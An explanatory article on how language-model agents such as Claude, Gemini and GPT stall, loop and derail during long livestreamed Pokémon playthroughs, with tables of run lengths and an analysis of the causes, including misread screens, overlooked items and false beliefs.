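# Stuck loops and derailments in long language-model game runs

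## What is a long game run, and what counts as being stuck?

Large language models are programs that take in text, and often images, and write text in reply. Since February 2025, several of them have played Pokémon games on public livestreams, some for weeks or months at a time. In a related project, the AI Village, groups of models have worked together in public since April 2025. A run is one playthrough, from a fresh start until the game is over or somebody resets or abandons it. To play, a model needs software that passes it pictures and data from the game, turns its replies into button presses and stores its notes. This software is called the scaffold, though many builders say "harness".

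In many of these runs, the model kept playing long after it had stopped making progress. Agents (models that act over many steps towards a goal) repeated the same failed moves for days or searched for things that don't exist in the game. It is hard to tell whether the model or the scaffold was at fault, because most of the evidence comes from roughly one run per model, with set-ups that differed in many ways at once.

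### One step of play

In the first public stream, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, played Pokémon Red, a 1990s game for Nintendo's Game Boy. David Hershey of Anthropic, who built the set-up, explained it a few days after launch in an interview, MLOps Community's *Claude Plays Pokémon* (2025). Play proceeds in steps, which other sources call actions or turns.

At the start of each step, the model receives a screenshot and a few facts that the scaffold reads from the game's memory, such as the character's current location. The model reads pixel art badly, and Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* reports that Hershey gave it access to game memory so that a misread screen would confuse it less. Most developers do something similar. The blog post *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased* reviewed nine of the better-known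 open-source set-ups and found only one that gave the model nothing but screenshots.

Next the model reasons in writing. Viewers could read a paragraph of this before each move, for example that a wild Zubat had appeared on the way to certain coordinates and that fleeing would save resources. The model then calls one of three tools. The first presses the A, B, Start, Select and four direction buttons. With the second, a navigator, the model names a spot on the current screen and the scaffold walks the character there, which helps because Claude had a poor grasp of where it was relative to its destination. The third edits the model's notes.

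The scaffold then carries out the request and takes a new screenshot, and the next step begins. The model receives nothing between screenshots. If it asks for several button presses in a row and an early one walks the character into a tree, it has to work out what went wrong from the final screenshot alone.

The model can use an earlier step only if the scaffold sends the record of it again, and the context window limits how much text and how many images the model can take into account at once. When Hershey gave the interview, the stream had been up for about three days and the counter showed 16,884 actions, each with its screenshot, far more than would fit. So after every 30 actions the model wrote a summary of them, the scaffold dropped the detailed history, and play continued from the summary. A context reset is the point at which older history disappears or is replaced by a summary. At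 the pace of those first days, about 15 seconds per action, a reset came every seven or eight minutes, or about 560 times before the interview.

Summaries of summaries either lose information or grow longer, so Hershey added what he calls a knowledge base, a set of notes that survives each reset. The notes sit inside the prompt, the text that the model reads at every step, and Claude alone chose what to put in them. An entry might record that electric attacks do extra damage to water Pokémon, or where a shop is. Hershey said in the interview that he was not sure this was the best way to manage memory. After a reset, the model's only record of its past is the summary and the notes, and a guess in the notes looks much like an observation.

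### Three settings

Claude Plays Pokémon began in June 2024 as a side project of Hershey's. His job was to help Anthropic's customers build agents, and he wanted somewhere to practise. He tried the game with each new Claude model until one played well enough to show publicly. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), the company's first statement about the project, presented it as evidence that the new model could pursue an open-ended task through tens of thousands of interactions. Hershey argues that most tests of language models consist of one question and one answer, and that ten hours of work is hard to grade, whereas in Pokémon it is easy to check whether the agent has beaten the next gym leader. He deliberately kept the scaffold plain. He told Engadget that he could have programmed a route through the game, but that would only have tested how well Claude follows instructions.

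Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no affiliation to Google, started Gemini Plays Pokémon on 28 March 2025, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue, a nearly identical sister version of Red. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes the set-up. It uses the cycle described above with different numbers (for example, a summary every 100 turns) and gives the model more help, including a map that fills in as the character explores. Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini, called a critic, also reviews recent play and points out errors. Zhang built the scaffold live during the first run and changed it when difficulties arose. Such a change by a stream's operator, whether to the prompt, the tools or the state of the game, is called a developer intervention. For the second run, he settled the design before it began. On his project page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025),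 he asks readers not to treat the stream as a benchmark, because Gemini and Claude have different tools and receive different information. He later moved on to Yellow Legacy, a fan-made reworking of Pokémon Yellow, and to Crystal, from the next generation of the games. Another independent developer set up GPT Plays Pokémon for OpenAI's models, and both projects eventually received some support from the labs, according to Mint's *How playing Pokémon became the ultimate test of AI’s intelligence*.

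AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage, opened the AI Village on 1 April 2025 with four models. According to Hindustan Times' *Bot on earth?*, two came from Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and two from OpenAI (o1 and GPT-4o). Adam Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* says that each agent has its own Linux computer with internet access, an email account and a place in a shared group chat. The organisers post a goal, usually a new one each Monday, such as organising an event or competing in a chess tournament. They then mostly leave the agents alone, sending perhaps one to four steering messages a week. Until August 2025 any viewer could also write in the chat, and viewers both rescued the agents and trolled them. Each step consists of a screenshot, some reasoning, then one click, command or message. After 40 actions the scaffold prompts the agent to write down whatever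 it wants to keep, adds this to the end of its memory file and starts a new session. When the file grows too long, the agent has to shorten it. Christine Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, counted 27 agents in 2026 and compares the Village to a field site rather than a controlled experiment.

### What the game asks for

In Pokémon Red and Blue, the player is a child who catches creatures, trains them in battle and crosses a fictional region to become its champion. The player earns a badge by beating the gym leader in each of eight towns, and needs all eight badges to enter Victory Road, a cave full of boulder puzzles. After the cave, the player has to defeat the Elite Four one after another, and then the Champion. A player who loses late in that series has to repeat the earlier battles. Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model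 Jev beat Pokémon Red* describes a program (not a language model) that beat all four, lost to the Champion and had to beat the four again. Beating the Champion puts the player in the Hall of Fame, and a run that gets there has completed the game.

Much of the region is closed at the start. Small trees block some paths until one of the player's Pokémon knows the move Cut. *Gemini 2.5* divides this requirement into four steps. The player must get the item that teaches Cut by finishing an episode aboard a ship, catch a Pokémon that can learn the move, add it to the team, and teach it the move. The move Surf lets the player cross water, and Strength lets the player move boulders. Both come from the Safari Zone, a park of four connected maps where each visit costs money and ends after 500 paces. Elsewhere, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings a drink from a vending machine. The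 seventh gym is locked until the player finds a key in a three-storey mansion.

The mazes lie between these gates. Mt. Moon, a cave on the way from the first badge to the second, has several levels joined by ladders. The headquarters of the company Silph has eleven floors and locked doors, and floor tiles in one criminal hideout send the character sliding in a set direction. Experienced human players find most of these places easy, but they are much harder for an agent that sees one screen at a time and soon loses the record of earlier screens.

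This structure makes the game useful for comparing runs. Players earn badges, get key items and leave caves in roughly the same order, so observers can use these events as milestones for measuring progress. The structure also means that playing well in general may not help at a gate. An agent can win every battle for a week and still not get past the guard if it has not thought of using the vending machine.

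Pokémon has almost no way to lose permanently. When the whole team faints, the player "blacks out", loses half their money and wakes at a Pokémon Center, where the team recovers. Bad play therefore usually lengthens a run rather than ending it, for as long as the operator keeps paying for the model.

### Stalls, loops and derailments

A stall is a long stretch of steps in which the run reaches no new milestone. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent four hours trying different ways to get off a single tile on the Cycling Road in Pokémon Blue, where a slope keeps pushing the character south.

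A loop is a stall in which the agent repeats the same actions or the same route. For example, *On getting unstuck*, a 2026 post about the Claude stream, reports that Claude repeatedly used Dig, a move that takes the player out of a cave, to return to the entrance of Mt. Moon.

A derailment is a stall in which the agent works steadily towards a wrong or impossible goal. For example, Gemini spent many hours in Pokémon Blue looking for an item called Tea to give to the thirsty guard. Tea is in the later remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, but not in Blue.

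There is no agreed length of time without progress that counts as being stuck. Zhang wrote before his second run that weeks might pass before he would consider Gemini truly stuck. Measuring progress by milestones also makes preparation look like failure. In one of Zhang's runs, Gemini lost to Misty, the second gym leader, then spent over 24 hours training two Pokémon whose types are strong against hers, and won the rematch. A chart of milestones shows the same flat line for that training as for a day of walking into walls, and only the record of what the agent did and wrote can distinguish them.

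Loops are also easier for an outsider to notice than derailments. Repetition shows up in a log of positions and button presses, so a fairly simple program could flag it. In a derailment, each step may be new and sensible given the goal, so an observer has to know that the goal is wrong to see the problem. A critic built on the same model may well share the agent's false belief about the goal. A derailment can also turn into a loop, and *Gemini 2.5* calls the two highly related. Once a mistaken goal is in both the summaries and the list of objectives, the agent tends to return to the same hopeless attempt.

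The Village has no badges, so its milestones have to come from the goals the organisers set. Kozobarich observes that agents often have no scoreboard at all for complex tasks. In those cases, whoever reads the transcript has to judge whether an agent is stuck, and readers can disagree about that in a way they can't about whether it earned a badge.

### Hours, steps and button presses

Anthropic's first chart of Claude's progress uses the number of actions as its horizontal axis, while Google's report on Gemini gives hours. No fixed rate converts actions into hours.

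A step is one decision, which may involve one button press or many. A walk with Hershey's navigator counts as one step however far the character goes, and the helper model that plans routes in Zhang's set-up has found paths of up to 150 moves. Counting steps shows how often the model had to make a decision, while counting presses shows how directly the character moved through the game. Suppose that two runs both leave the same cave. The first takes 1,000 steps with one press each, for 1,000 presses, and the second takes 400 steps with five presses each, for 2,000. The second run did much better in steps but half as well in presses, perhaps because the character wandered between screenshots.

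Measuring a run in hours accounts for the model's speed. If a step takes ten seconds in the first run and 40 in the second, where the model writes more before it acts, the first run leaves the cave in under three hours and the second takes almost four and a half. Google chose hours because models take different amounts of time per action. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model than Pro, needed more actions to reach its goals but took much less time per action. Hours also include work that a count of the main model's steps leaves out, such as the time a critic spends reading. But they depend on how fast the company's servers respond, which has nothing to do with how well the model plays.

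Calendar time is the least reliable measure. The Pokémon streams could run day and night. The Village started at two hours a day and, according to the AI Village newsletter, now runs for eight hours each weekday, so a Village agent that has been stuck "for a week" has been stuck for at most 40 hours of running time. In the first days of its stream, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took more than 9,000 steps in 40 hours.

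## How far did each attempt get, and what ended it?

Eight of the runs in the table below finished the game. The first was Gemini 2.5 Pro, in May 2025, and the latest was Claude Fable 5, whose win Anthropic announced in June 2026. The others stopped before finishing because somebody gave up on a stuck agent, a newer model took over the stream, or the operator had set a limit in advance.

Hours marked "est." come from the run's average pace or from a count of days. A dash means there is no reliable figure. The stall column gives the longest stall that observers measured or described, but longer stalls may have gone unrecorded.

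| Run | Game | Furthest point | Steps | Hours | Longest stall on record | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, unstreamed | Red | Third badge | about 35,000 | 150 (est.) | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, second public attempt | Red | Second badge | about 35,000 | 150 (est.) | 78 hours in Mt. Moon | Reset in a hopeless stall |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, third public attempt | Red | Third badge, Flash | over 200,000 | 1,000 (est.) | about 97,000 steps, 500 hours | Abandoned in a stall |
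| Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 | Red | Around the fourth gym | – | – | Months between them | Newer model |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Red | Eighth badge, Victory Road | about 230,000 | 1,400 (est.) | 112,000 steps in the Cinnabar Mansion | Newer model |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Red | Victory Road | 30,000 to get there | – | Months in Victory Road | Newer model |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Red | Finished, May 2026 | Not comparable | – | Nearly a day on one boulder puzzle | Completion |
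| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | Blue | Finished, May 2025 | about 106,500 | 813 | "Many hours" looking for Tea | Completion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | Blue | Finished | 36,801 | 406 | "Many hours" repeating Victory Road | Completion |
| Gemini, plainer scaffold | Blue | Finished, about March 2026 | – | – | – | Completion |
| o3 | Red | Finished | 18,184 | over 360 (est.) | Rock Tunnel, length unknown | Completion |
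| GPT-5 | Red | Finished | 6,470 | 170 (est.) | – | Completion |
| GPT-5.1 | Crystal | Finished | 9,454 | 108 | – | Completion |
| Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's run | FireRed | Finished, by June 2026 | – | – | – | Completion |
| Claude Fable 5, independent test | FireRed | First badge, Route 3 | 2,000 | 7 | About 700 steps in Viridian Forest | Step limit |
| Claude Fable 5, two more tests | Sapphire; a fan-made game | – | 2,000 each | 7 (Sapphire) | – | Step limit |

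### Claude's early attempts

Anthropic's first chart of Claude's progress came from an unstreamed run in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three badges in about 35,000 actions. The public stream started again from the beginning. Some accounts count a short opening test as the stream's first attempt, which makes the long run the third, while others leave the test out and call the long run the second. We can tell that these are the same runs because a viewer at the time and Engadget both describe Claude's trick of letting its whole team faint to get out of Mt. Moon, but the viewer places it in the second run and Engadget in the third. The table counts the test as the first attempt.

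On the second attempt, Claude took 78 hours to get out of Mt. Moon, about half the run. Accounts differ on where it went next. According to one, it reached Vermilion City with two badges, but failed because it never worked out that it had to talk to Bill, an inventor who lives north of Cerulean City. These claims contradict each other, because the road south from Cerulean to Vermilion stays shut until the player has visited Bill. According to another account, Claude repeatedly searched the southern wall of Cerulean in the attempt's last days, which is consistent with it never having visited Bill. So the attempt most likely ended in Cerulean. By then Claude's notes were almost entirely false, and the stream's operator asked viewers to vote on a reset.

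The second attempt, which was streamed, stopped at about 35,000 actions. The figure for the unstreamed run is the same, and people have since confused the two. Qingze Hu, in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026), credits the streamed run with getting near the third gym in 35,000 actions, but it was the unstreamed run that got that far, and the streamed run had one badge fewer at the same count.

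The third attempt took 69 hours to get past the Mt. Moon area. It later won a third badge, and at around action 118,000 it got Flash, a move that lights up dark caves. Some 500 hours later, at about action 215,000, it was still stuck. Nearly half of its actions came after the last clear sign of progress, and it never won a fourth badge.

Four more Claude models came out during 2025, but none made real progress in the story beyond that point. Team Rocket's hideout and the fourth gym, both in Celadon City, held them up for months. They reached the same obstacles in fewer steps than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had, but a table of furthest milestones doesn't show this improvement because it doesn't record how many steps each model took.

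### Where 230,000 steps went

Opus 4.5 was the first Claude model to get through the hideout. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* (2026) gives step counts for the main parts of its run. Julian Bradshaw posted the piece, and a friend who had watched much of the stream wrote most of it. The last row below is the rest of the total, which covers the later gyms, a trip back for the move Strength, travel, and the time in Victory Road up to roughly step 230,000.

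| Part of the run | Steps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Everything before Silph Co. | 29,000 | 13% |
| Silph Co. | 50,000 | 22% |
| Safari Zone | 8,000 | 3% |
| Cinnabar Mansion | 112,000 | 49% |
| Everything else | 31,000 | 13% |

Opus 4.5 spent about 70% of the run in two buildings, Silph Co. and the mansion. In Silph Co., it went from floor to floor for weeks without picking up the key card that opens the doors, then picked it up on one visit for no reason that viewers could see. The mansion, with its switches and barriers, took more than twice as many steps as Silph Co. The post calls the mansion a multi-month saga, which looks too long. Opus 4.5 took its first 48,854 steps in a little over 300 hours, and at that pace the mansion's 112,000 steps would take about 700 hours, or a month of non-stop play.

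Progress before Silph Co. was just as uneven. Claude spent about 8,000 steps circling the fourth gym without finding the way in, and about 9,000 more at one spot in Team Rocket's hideout. Including these, four places account for some 179,000 of the 230,000 steps. But Opus 4.5 got through Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had needed 78 hours, or roughly 18,000 steps. The Safari Zone, which viewers had feared most, was one of the quicker parts.

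The total therefore mostly reflects the worst stalls and is a poor guide to how the agent played the rest of the time. Without Silph Co. and the mansion, Opus 4.5's count would have been about 68,000 steps. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, so it looks about seven times as efficient by the totals, but only a little over twice as efficient when the two buildings are left out of the Opus 4.5 run. The lower ratio is generous to Opus 4.5, because the 30,000 steps include the time Opus 4.6 spent in the same buildings. Opus 4.6 did better by either measure, but most of the apparent improvement comes from the two places where the Opus 4.5 run went badly.

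The length of a stall is also not always obvious. After its 8,000 steps around the fourth gym, Opus 4.5 left to do other things, including clearing the hideout. It came back more than 13,000 steps later and found the entrance almost immediately. Over 21,000 steps passed between its first visit and its entry, but only about 8,000 of them count as a stall at the gym, because the agent made progress elsewhere during the rest.

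### From Victory Road to the Hall of Fame

Opus 4.5 won all eight badges and entered the Victory Road cave, but it couldn't make out the floor switches where the boulders have to go. About two weeks later, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and Hershey restarted the game with the new model. Opus 4.6 reached the cave far sooner and solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could. The later puzzles had too many possible tiles for this to work. Opus 4.6 stayed in the cave for months, until the stream switched to Opus 4.7.

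Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026, after spending nearly a day on one of the boulder puzzles and taking a couple of tries to beat the Elite Four. Its step total is hard to compare with those of earlier models because Hershey had changed the scaffold to allow longer sequences of button presses in one step. One viewer who commented on *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* suspects that Opus 4.7 pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to cover the same ground, but nobody has published that count.

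Stalls are harder to measure in this run too, because Opus 4.7 tended to leave a dungeon when it met difficulty and go to another part of the game. The log often shows it entering one dungeon, completing one or more tasks elsewhere, and only later finishing the first. An observer can tell how long the whole game took, but only roughly how long the agent was stuck in any one place.

### Gemini and the OpenAI models

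Gemini 2.5 Pro's first run took 813 hours and about 106,500 actions, according to Google. Another tally lists 816 hours. The action count is less certain because the stream's timer and action counter were both off for roughly the first 48 hours. Zhang later corrected the timer, but by late April he had not corrected the counter because he couldn't tell how many actions it had missed. If the final figure still has that gap, it is too low by perhaps 6,000 actions.

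The second run used a newer version of the model and a finished scaffold, and took half the hours and about a third of the actions of the first. Gemini needed five visits to get both moves from the Safari Zone, down from 17, but it reached the Elite Four with a weaker team than in the first run and needed seven tries to become Champion. After some of those defeats, it spent many hours walking through Victory Road and solving the puzzles again, although it could have flown straight to the end. Zhang has since removed more and more of the scaffold, and around March 2026 Gemini finished Blue with roughly as much help as Claude gets on its stream.

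OpenAI's models have the lowest step counts. According to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*, o3 finished Red in 18,184 steps over more than 15 days, and GPT-5 finished it in 6,470 steps over about seven days. Each step is a decision by the model, although the article treats it as a pace walked by the character. GPT-5 needed 36% as many steps as o3 but close to half as many days, because it took longer per step (about a minute and a half, against a little over a minute). GPT-5.1 then finished Crystal, a longer game, in 9,454 steps and 108 hours.

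In *Twitch Plays Pokémon*, thousands of viewers typed button presses at the same time and finished Red in 392 hours, a little over 16 days. That is close to the time Gemini's second run took. People playing alone are much faster. Players who record their times on a tracking website average about 26 hours, though that figure covers only people who finished and chose to record their times.

### Runs since May 2026

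In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished FireRed, the 2004 remake of Red, from screenshots alone, with no map, navigator or data from the game's memory. This is the most impressive result since Opus 4.7's win, but also the one reported in the least detail. Anthropic released a time-lapse video but, as Hu points out, gave no step count, cost or number of attempts. Without the number of attempts, readers can't tell whether Fable 5 finishes the game reliably or did so once in several tries.

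Hu then tested Fable 5 independently, with a scaffold of about 800 lines that supplied only screenshots and the model's own notes and summaries. The model played a Chinese translation of FireRed on 13 July 2026, with a limit of 2,000 steps. It won the first badge at step 1,785 and was on the road to Mt. Moon when the limit ended the run. The slowest stretch was Viridian Forest, a small maze before the first gym. After beating the last trainer there, the model took about 700 steps to reach the next town, over a third of the run.

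Two more tests used the same limit. *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* describes Hu's 7 August run of a game from the same generation as FireRed but set in a different region, which took 7 hours and 11 minutes. For *The Brave Wanderer*, Hu picked a fan-made game from January 2026 because the model could not have memorised its map. None of the three tests got far enough to show how Fable 5 copes with Silph Co. or Victory Road.

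Tom's Hardware reports that the decision program Jev finished Red in September 2026, in under a week, while Claude Opus 5 kept rewriting Jev's list of options. This completion belongs in a separate category because the language model did not play the game itself and the scaffold changed during the run.

### What the endings leave unknown

Only a completed run has a total time. When a run stops early for any reason, it shows only that finishing would have taken longer than the time already spent. Google's chart comparing Gemini models marks where an unfinished run stopped and sensibly treats that point as a lower bound on the time to the next milestone.

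Someone has to judge a stall hopeless before resetting a run, and such judgements have often been wrong. Viewers regularly declared the Opus 4.5 run doomed and called on Hershey to step in, but each time before Victory Road the agent eventually found its way out. During Claude 3.7 Sonnet's third attempt, one follower saw basically no chance that it would question its mistaken idea about the route past Mt. Moon, but it reached Cerulean City soon afterwards. About 140 hours into o3's game, a Popverse writer reported that the agent was making hardly any progress in Rock Tunnel despite a hugely overtrained team, and doubted that it would do well. This was probably the run that finished in just over 15 days, which would mean it was not yet halfway. If an operator had stopped it then, it would have been recorded as a failure at Rock Tunnel.

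Waiting may not free every stuck agent. The second Claude attempt, with its false notes, may have been beyond recovery, but the reset makes that impossible to check.

When a run stops because Anthropic has released a newer model, the timing doesn't depend on how the run is going, so the operator isn't picking out the bad runs. It's still unknown whether Opus 4.5 would have finished. One person who followed the run closely expected it to, given unlimited time, because it had already escaped from places that looked just as bad. But Opus 4.6, a stronger player, had much the same trouble with the switches and was still in Victory Road months later. Opus 4.6's failure is the stronger evidence because it happened in the same cave, whereas Opus 4.5's escapes were from other places, such as Silph Co.

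Cut-offs also distort any average completion time. Slow runs are more likely to be unfinished when the next model comes out, so fast runs are overrepresented among the completed ones. The 26-hour figure for people has the same flaw, since players who gave up never recorded a time.

A limit set in advance is the cleanest way to end a run, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how the run is going. Extrapolating from 2,000 steps, Hu estimated that finishing FireRed would take tens of thousands of steps and cost a low four-figure sum in dollars. Hu reasoned that a person needs about 25 hours and that the 2,000 steps had advanced the game's clock by about 19 minutes, but that ratio gives about 158,000 steps and $5,800. Both estimates assume a constant pace, which Hu acknowledges is doubtful given the mazes ahead. The Opus 4.5 run's pace was far from constant, as it took 29,000 steps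 to reach Silph Co. and then spent 50,000 inside it.

### One run per model

Even a finished run is only one sample of how long a model takes. If an agent makes repeated trips through a building and has the same small chance of finding the key on each trip, two attempts by the same model would differ in length by a factor of three or more about half the time. Real agents aren't this simple, because good notes can raise the chance from one trip to the next and false ones can lower it. But this is a fair approximation of Opus 4.5 in Silph Co., where it walked past the key card for weeks before taking it.

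The length of a whole playthrough should vary proportionally less than the length of a single stall, because bad luck in one place can cancel good luck in another, but only if many places contribute to the total. When two buildings make up 70% of the steps, the total is nearly as unpredictable as the time spent in those buildings.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs come closest to a repeated trial. At 35,000 actions it had three badges in one run and two in another, and the third public attempt got permanently stuck at three badges after far more play. Bradshaw, who had watched several attempts, wrote that the time Claude needed around Mt. Moon varied wildly with how it happened to wander, so the similar times of 78 and 69 hours are weak evidence of consistency. The unstreamed run may also have been the best of several.

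Small accidents can also affect a run. Gemini once failed a visit to the Safari Zone because its bag was full and it couldn't accept the item it had come for. Opus 4.7 probably benefited from not having Dig, a move that earlier Claude models often used when confused, losing their progress in the cave. It got the item that teaches Dig when none of its Pokémon could learn the move, and later threw the item away to make room. Viewers commenting on *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* disagree about how much this mattered. One counts it as a real stroke of luck. Another thinks Dig would only have wasted time, because Opus 4.7 had good notes on the boulder puzzles and solved them again quickly when it needed to. There has been no second run with Dig in the team, which would help settle this.

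Bradshaw suggested in April 2025 that a rigorous comparison would need at least ten full playthroughs per model. Under the simple assumption above, an average over ten attempts would usually be within about a third of the true figure. That is enough to distinguish Opus 4.6 from Opus 4.5 if the real gap is sevenfold, but barely enough if it is twofold. Bradshaw expected ten playthroughs to take perhaps a year, by which time there would be new models to test. At GPT-5's pace, they would take ten weeks if run one after another, and an operator could save time by running them in parallel. The main obstacle would then be money, since ten games of FireRed with Fable 5 would cost about $58,000 at the prices Hu paid and with the corrected ratio.

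## What mistakes started the stalls?

Viewers can often trace a stall to the error that started it, even in a single run, by reading the model's written reasoning. Most such accounts are about Claude. The most detailed is Bradshaw's *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* (2025), whose main writer is the same friend who later described Opus 4.7's win. The written reasoning is imperfect evidence because a model might notice something on the screen without mentioning it. Several stalls also had more than one cause.

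### Misread screens

In early 2025, language models playing Pokémon could not reliably tell doors, buildings, trees, people and obstacles apart. This caused trouble within minutes of the start, when a new player has to choose a first Pokémon from several Poké Balls, the capsules that hold the creatures. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the current model, Bradshaw's friend showed this screen to various language models. All of them had difficulty locating the balls or identifying the one they had chosen, and sometimes a model accidentally accepted the wrong Pokémon. Opus 4.5 had no trouble with the same screen, and recent Gemini and GPT models have none either.

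Julian Togelius, who studies games and AI at New York University, also says in NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge* that a language model's first challenge in a game is to work out what the pixels mean.

Misreadings became rarer with newer models, but a single one could still stall a run. In Silph Co., Opus 4.7 had the Card Key, which opens the building's locked doors, but mistook a door for a conveyor belt. Most people would notice that a conveyor belt makes no sense there. The model couldn't work out where to use the key, left to do something else, and solved the problem only after it came back.

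Some misreadings come from knowing a different Pokémon game. The models all play versions of Red and Blue with colour added, in which the roofs in Cerulean City are blue. In later games, Pokémon Centers have red roofs and shops have blue ones, so every model at first mistakes Cerulean's Pokémon Center for a shop. Opus 4.7 walked past it even though it was marked "Poké", and reconsidered only when it found another building marked "Mart". Knowledge of a different game also led Gemini to search for Tea, an item from the remakes.

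### In view but unnoticed

To reach the fourth gym, where the leader is Erika, the player has to remove a small tree with Cut. Opus 4.5 knew that Cut had something to do with getting in. But it spent about four days, or 8,000 steps, walking in a circle around the top of the gym and looking for a way through. It mostly tried to walk through solid walls, and it also tried to use Cut on the roof. (The two figures don't quite match. At the run's average pace, 8,000 steps would take about two days.)

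In one screenshot, probably from the later visit when Claude finally got into the gym, the tree is in plain view as Claude walks past it looking for an open path. Minutes later, Claude gave up and spotted the tree on its way back. More trees stand between the gym's entrance and Erika, and Claude took a few hours to notice those.

Claude had similar trouble with the sliding arrow tiles in Team Rocket's hideout. At one spot, the only way forward was over two left-pointing arrows just to the character's left, but Claude knew that the elevator it wanted was to the right. It visited the spot dozens of times and seemed to notice the arrows fewer than five times. It also kept stepping onto some green boxes as though they were arrow tiles, although it could usually tell the two apart elsewhere in the building.

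Hershey had recently changed the scaffold to label arrow tiles the way it labels obstructions. Bradshaw thinks this made the hideout easier than it had been for earlier models. But it may not have helped at this spot, since a tile labeled like a wall is easy to rule out.

*Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* compares these failures to inattentional blindness in people, as when viewers concentrating on a basketball game fail to see a man in a gorilla suit walk through it. Bradshaw's friend suspects that Claude's attention mechanisms, which give some parts of the input more weight than others, screen out whatever seems irrelevant to the current goal. This is a guess from watching the stream, and the post has no measurements from inside the model. But it explains the green boxes better than poor vision does. A model that couldn't tell a box from an arrow should make that mistake throughout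 the building, but Claude made it mainly when it was close to its goal.

### The imagined elevator

Claude also reported things that weren't there, usually things it was looking for. The elevator in the hideout doesn't look much like one, and a reader of Bradshaw's post called it a "weird rug thing". After hours of searching for it, Claude wrote "I FOUND THE ELEVATOR!" when it was looking at tables. Another time, beside the left-pointing arrows, it mistook a grey wall for the elevator.

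*On getting unstuck* suggests that Claude could hardly tell an elevator door from a pair of tables if it had never seen either. That may explain the mistake about the tables, but not the one about the wall, because Claude had already seen the real elevator by then. The elevator was in the direction of the wall, so Claude's correct belief about where the elevator was probably contributed to the false sighting. The false sighting may in turn have prolonged the stall at the arrows, since an agent that thinks it can see its goal on the right has little reason to look left.

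Opus 4.7 imagines things near its goal much less often. It also misreads the screen less often in general, so viewers can't tell whether it has become less prone to wishful seeing in particular.

### Wrong beliefs about what matters

Opus 4.5 treated items on the ground as worthless, which viewers had not seen other Claude models do. This did little harm until Silph Co., where the Card Key lies on the ground in an out-of-the-way part of the building.

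Claude decided that whatever it needed was not an item on the ground. It then kept checking the floors for something else, and walked right next to items without picking them up. The game draws these items as Poké Balls, and the scaffold added a small text label to show that a person or an item was there, but Claude still missed most of them. The few times it noticed the Card Key, it often dismissed it as an unimportant person. With so many floors to search, it also lost its record of where it had already looked.

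During its third attempt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stalled at Mt. Moon because the game uses the name Route 4 for the road on both sides of the mountain. Claude knew that Route 4 leads to Cerulean City and concluded that it could get there from the near side without crossing the cave. Whenever it wandered into Mt. Moon and made real progress towards the exit, it let its whole team faint so that it would wake up outside and could keep looking for a nonexistent road around the cave. The mistake was a plausible but false conclusion drawn from the road's correct name, not an error of vision.

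Opus 4.7 made a less serious error in Rock Tunnel, a dark cave. When it had trouble there, it left to get Flash to light the cave. But its scaffold was already highlighting the tiles it could walk on, so darkness was not the problem and the trip only wasted time.

### Forgotten errands

The second Claude attempt probably ended because Claude never visited Bill. This was a planning failure, because the errand leads north, away from the next town. Claude stayed in Cerulean City, walked in circles, kept re-entering the same buildings and complained that the game might be broken.

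GamesRadar+'s *An AI's mission to teach itself Pokemon Red* describes a later episode, probably from the third attempt. Claude had spent dozens of hours looking for the way out of the city, which leads through a house and down a path on the right. It finally got through the house, but then jumped down a ledge to talk to a person outside the gym, with whom it had almost certainly spoken before. The ledge can't be climbed back up, so Claude was in the city again. When the article appeared, it was stuck in a back garden.

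Bradshaw's friend describes Opus 4.5 as obsessed with short-term goals and unwilling to do two things at once. In the Safari Zone, for example, it searched methodically and found Surf but left the Gold Teeth on the ground nearby, even though it had mentioned them earlier and knew that the park's warden exchanges them for Strength. Its low opinion of items on the ground may also have contributed.

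Claude had finished the Cinnabar Mansion before it realised it would need Strength. It went back and followed its notes to reach the teeth quickly. Missing the teeth delayed it far less than missing the visit to Bill, because this time Claude knew what it lacked and where to get it.

Gemini's full bag in the Safari Zone was also a planning error, since it could have made room before paying to enter. In rare cases, wasted visits could end a run. The Cutting Room Floor's *Bugs:Pokémon Red and Blue* explains that each visit costs 500 of the game's currency. A player with no money, nothing left to sell, no trainers left to beat and no Meowth that can earn coins in battle can never get in, and so can't finish the game. The designers fixed this in Yellow by admitting players who can't pay the full price. None of the recorded runs ended this way.

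### Was poor vision the main cause?

The best evidence that poor vision started stalls comes from the boulder puzzles in Victory Road. According to Bradshaw's friend, neither Opus 4.5 nor Opus 4.6 could see the floor switches, and Opus 4.6 eventually began to doubt that there was a switch. Opus 4.7 could see them, even without the zoom tool that Hershey had added, and it finished the game.

A comparison of Claude releases also suggests that poor vision held the runs back. Every Claude model since 3.7 Sonnet has known a great deal about Pokémon Red from text on the internet, including who the fourth gym leader is. This knowledge was not much use to models that couldn't recognise the same things on the screen. As vision improved, the runs got further, while the models' knowledge of the story changed little. But Claude's note-taking and its ability to notice repetition improved over the same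 releases, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of vision.

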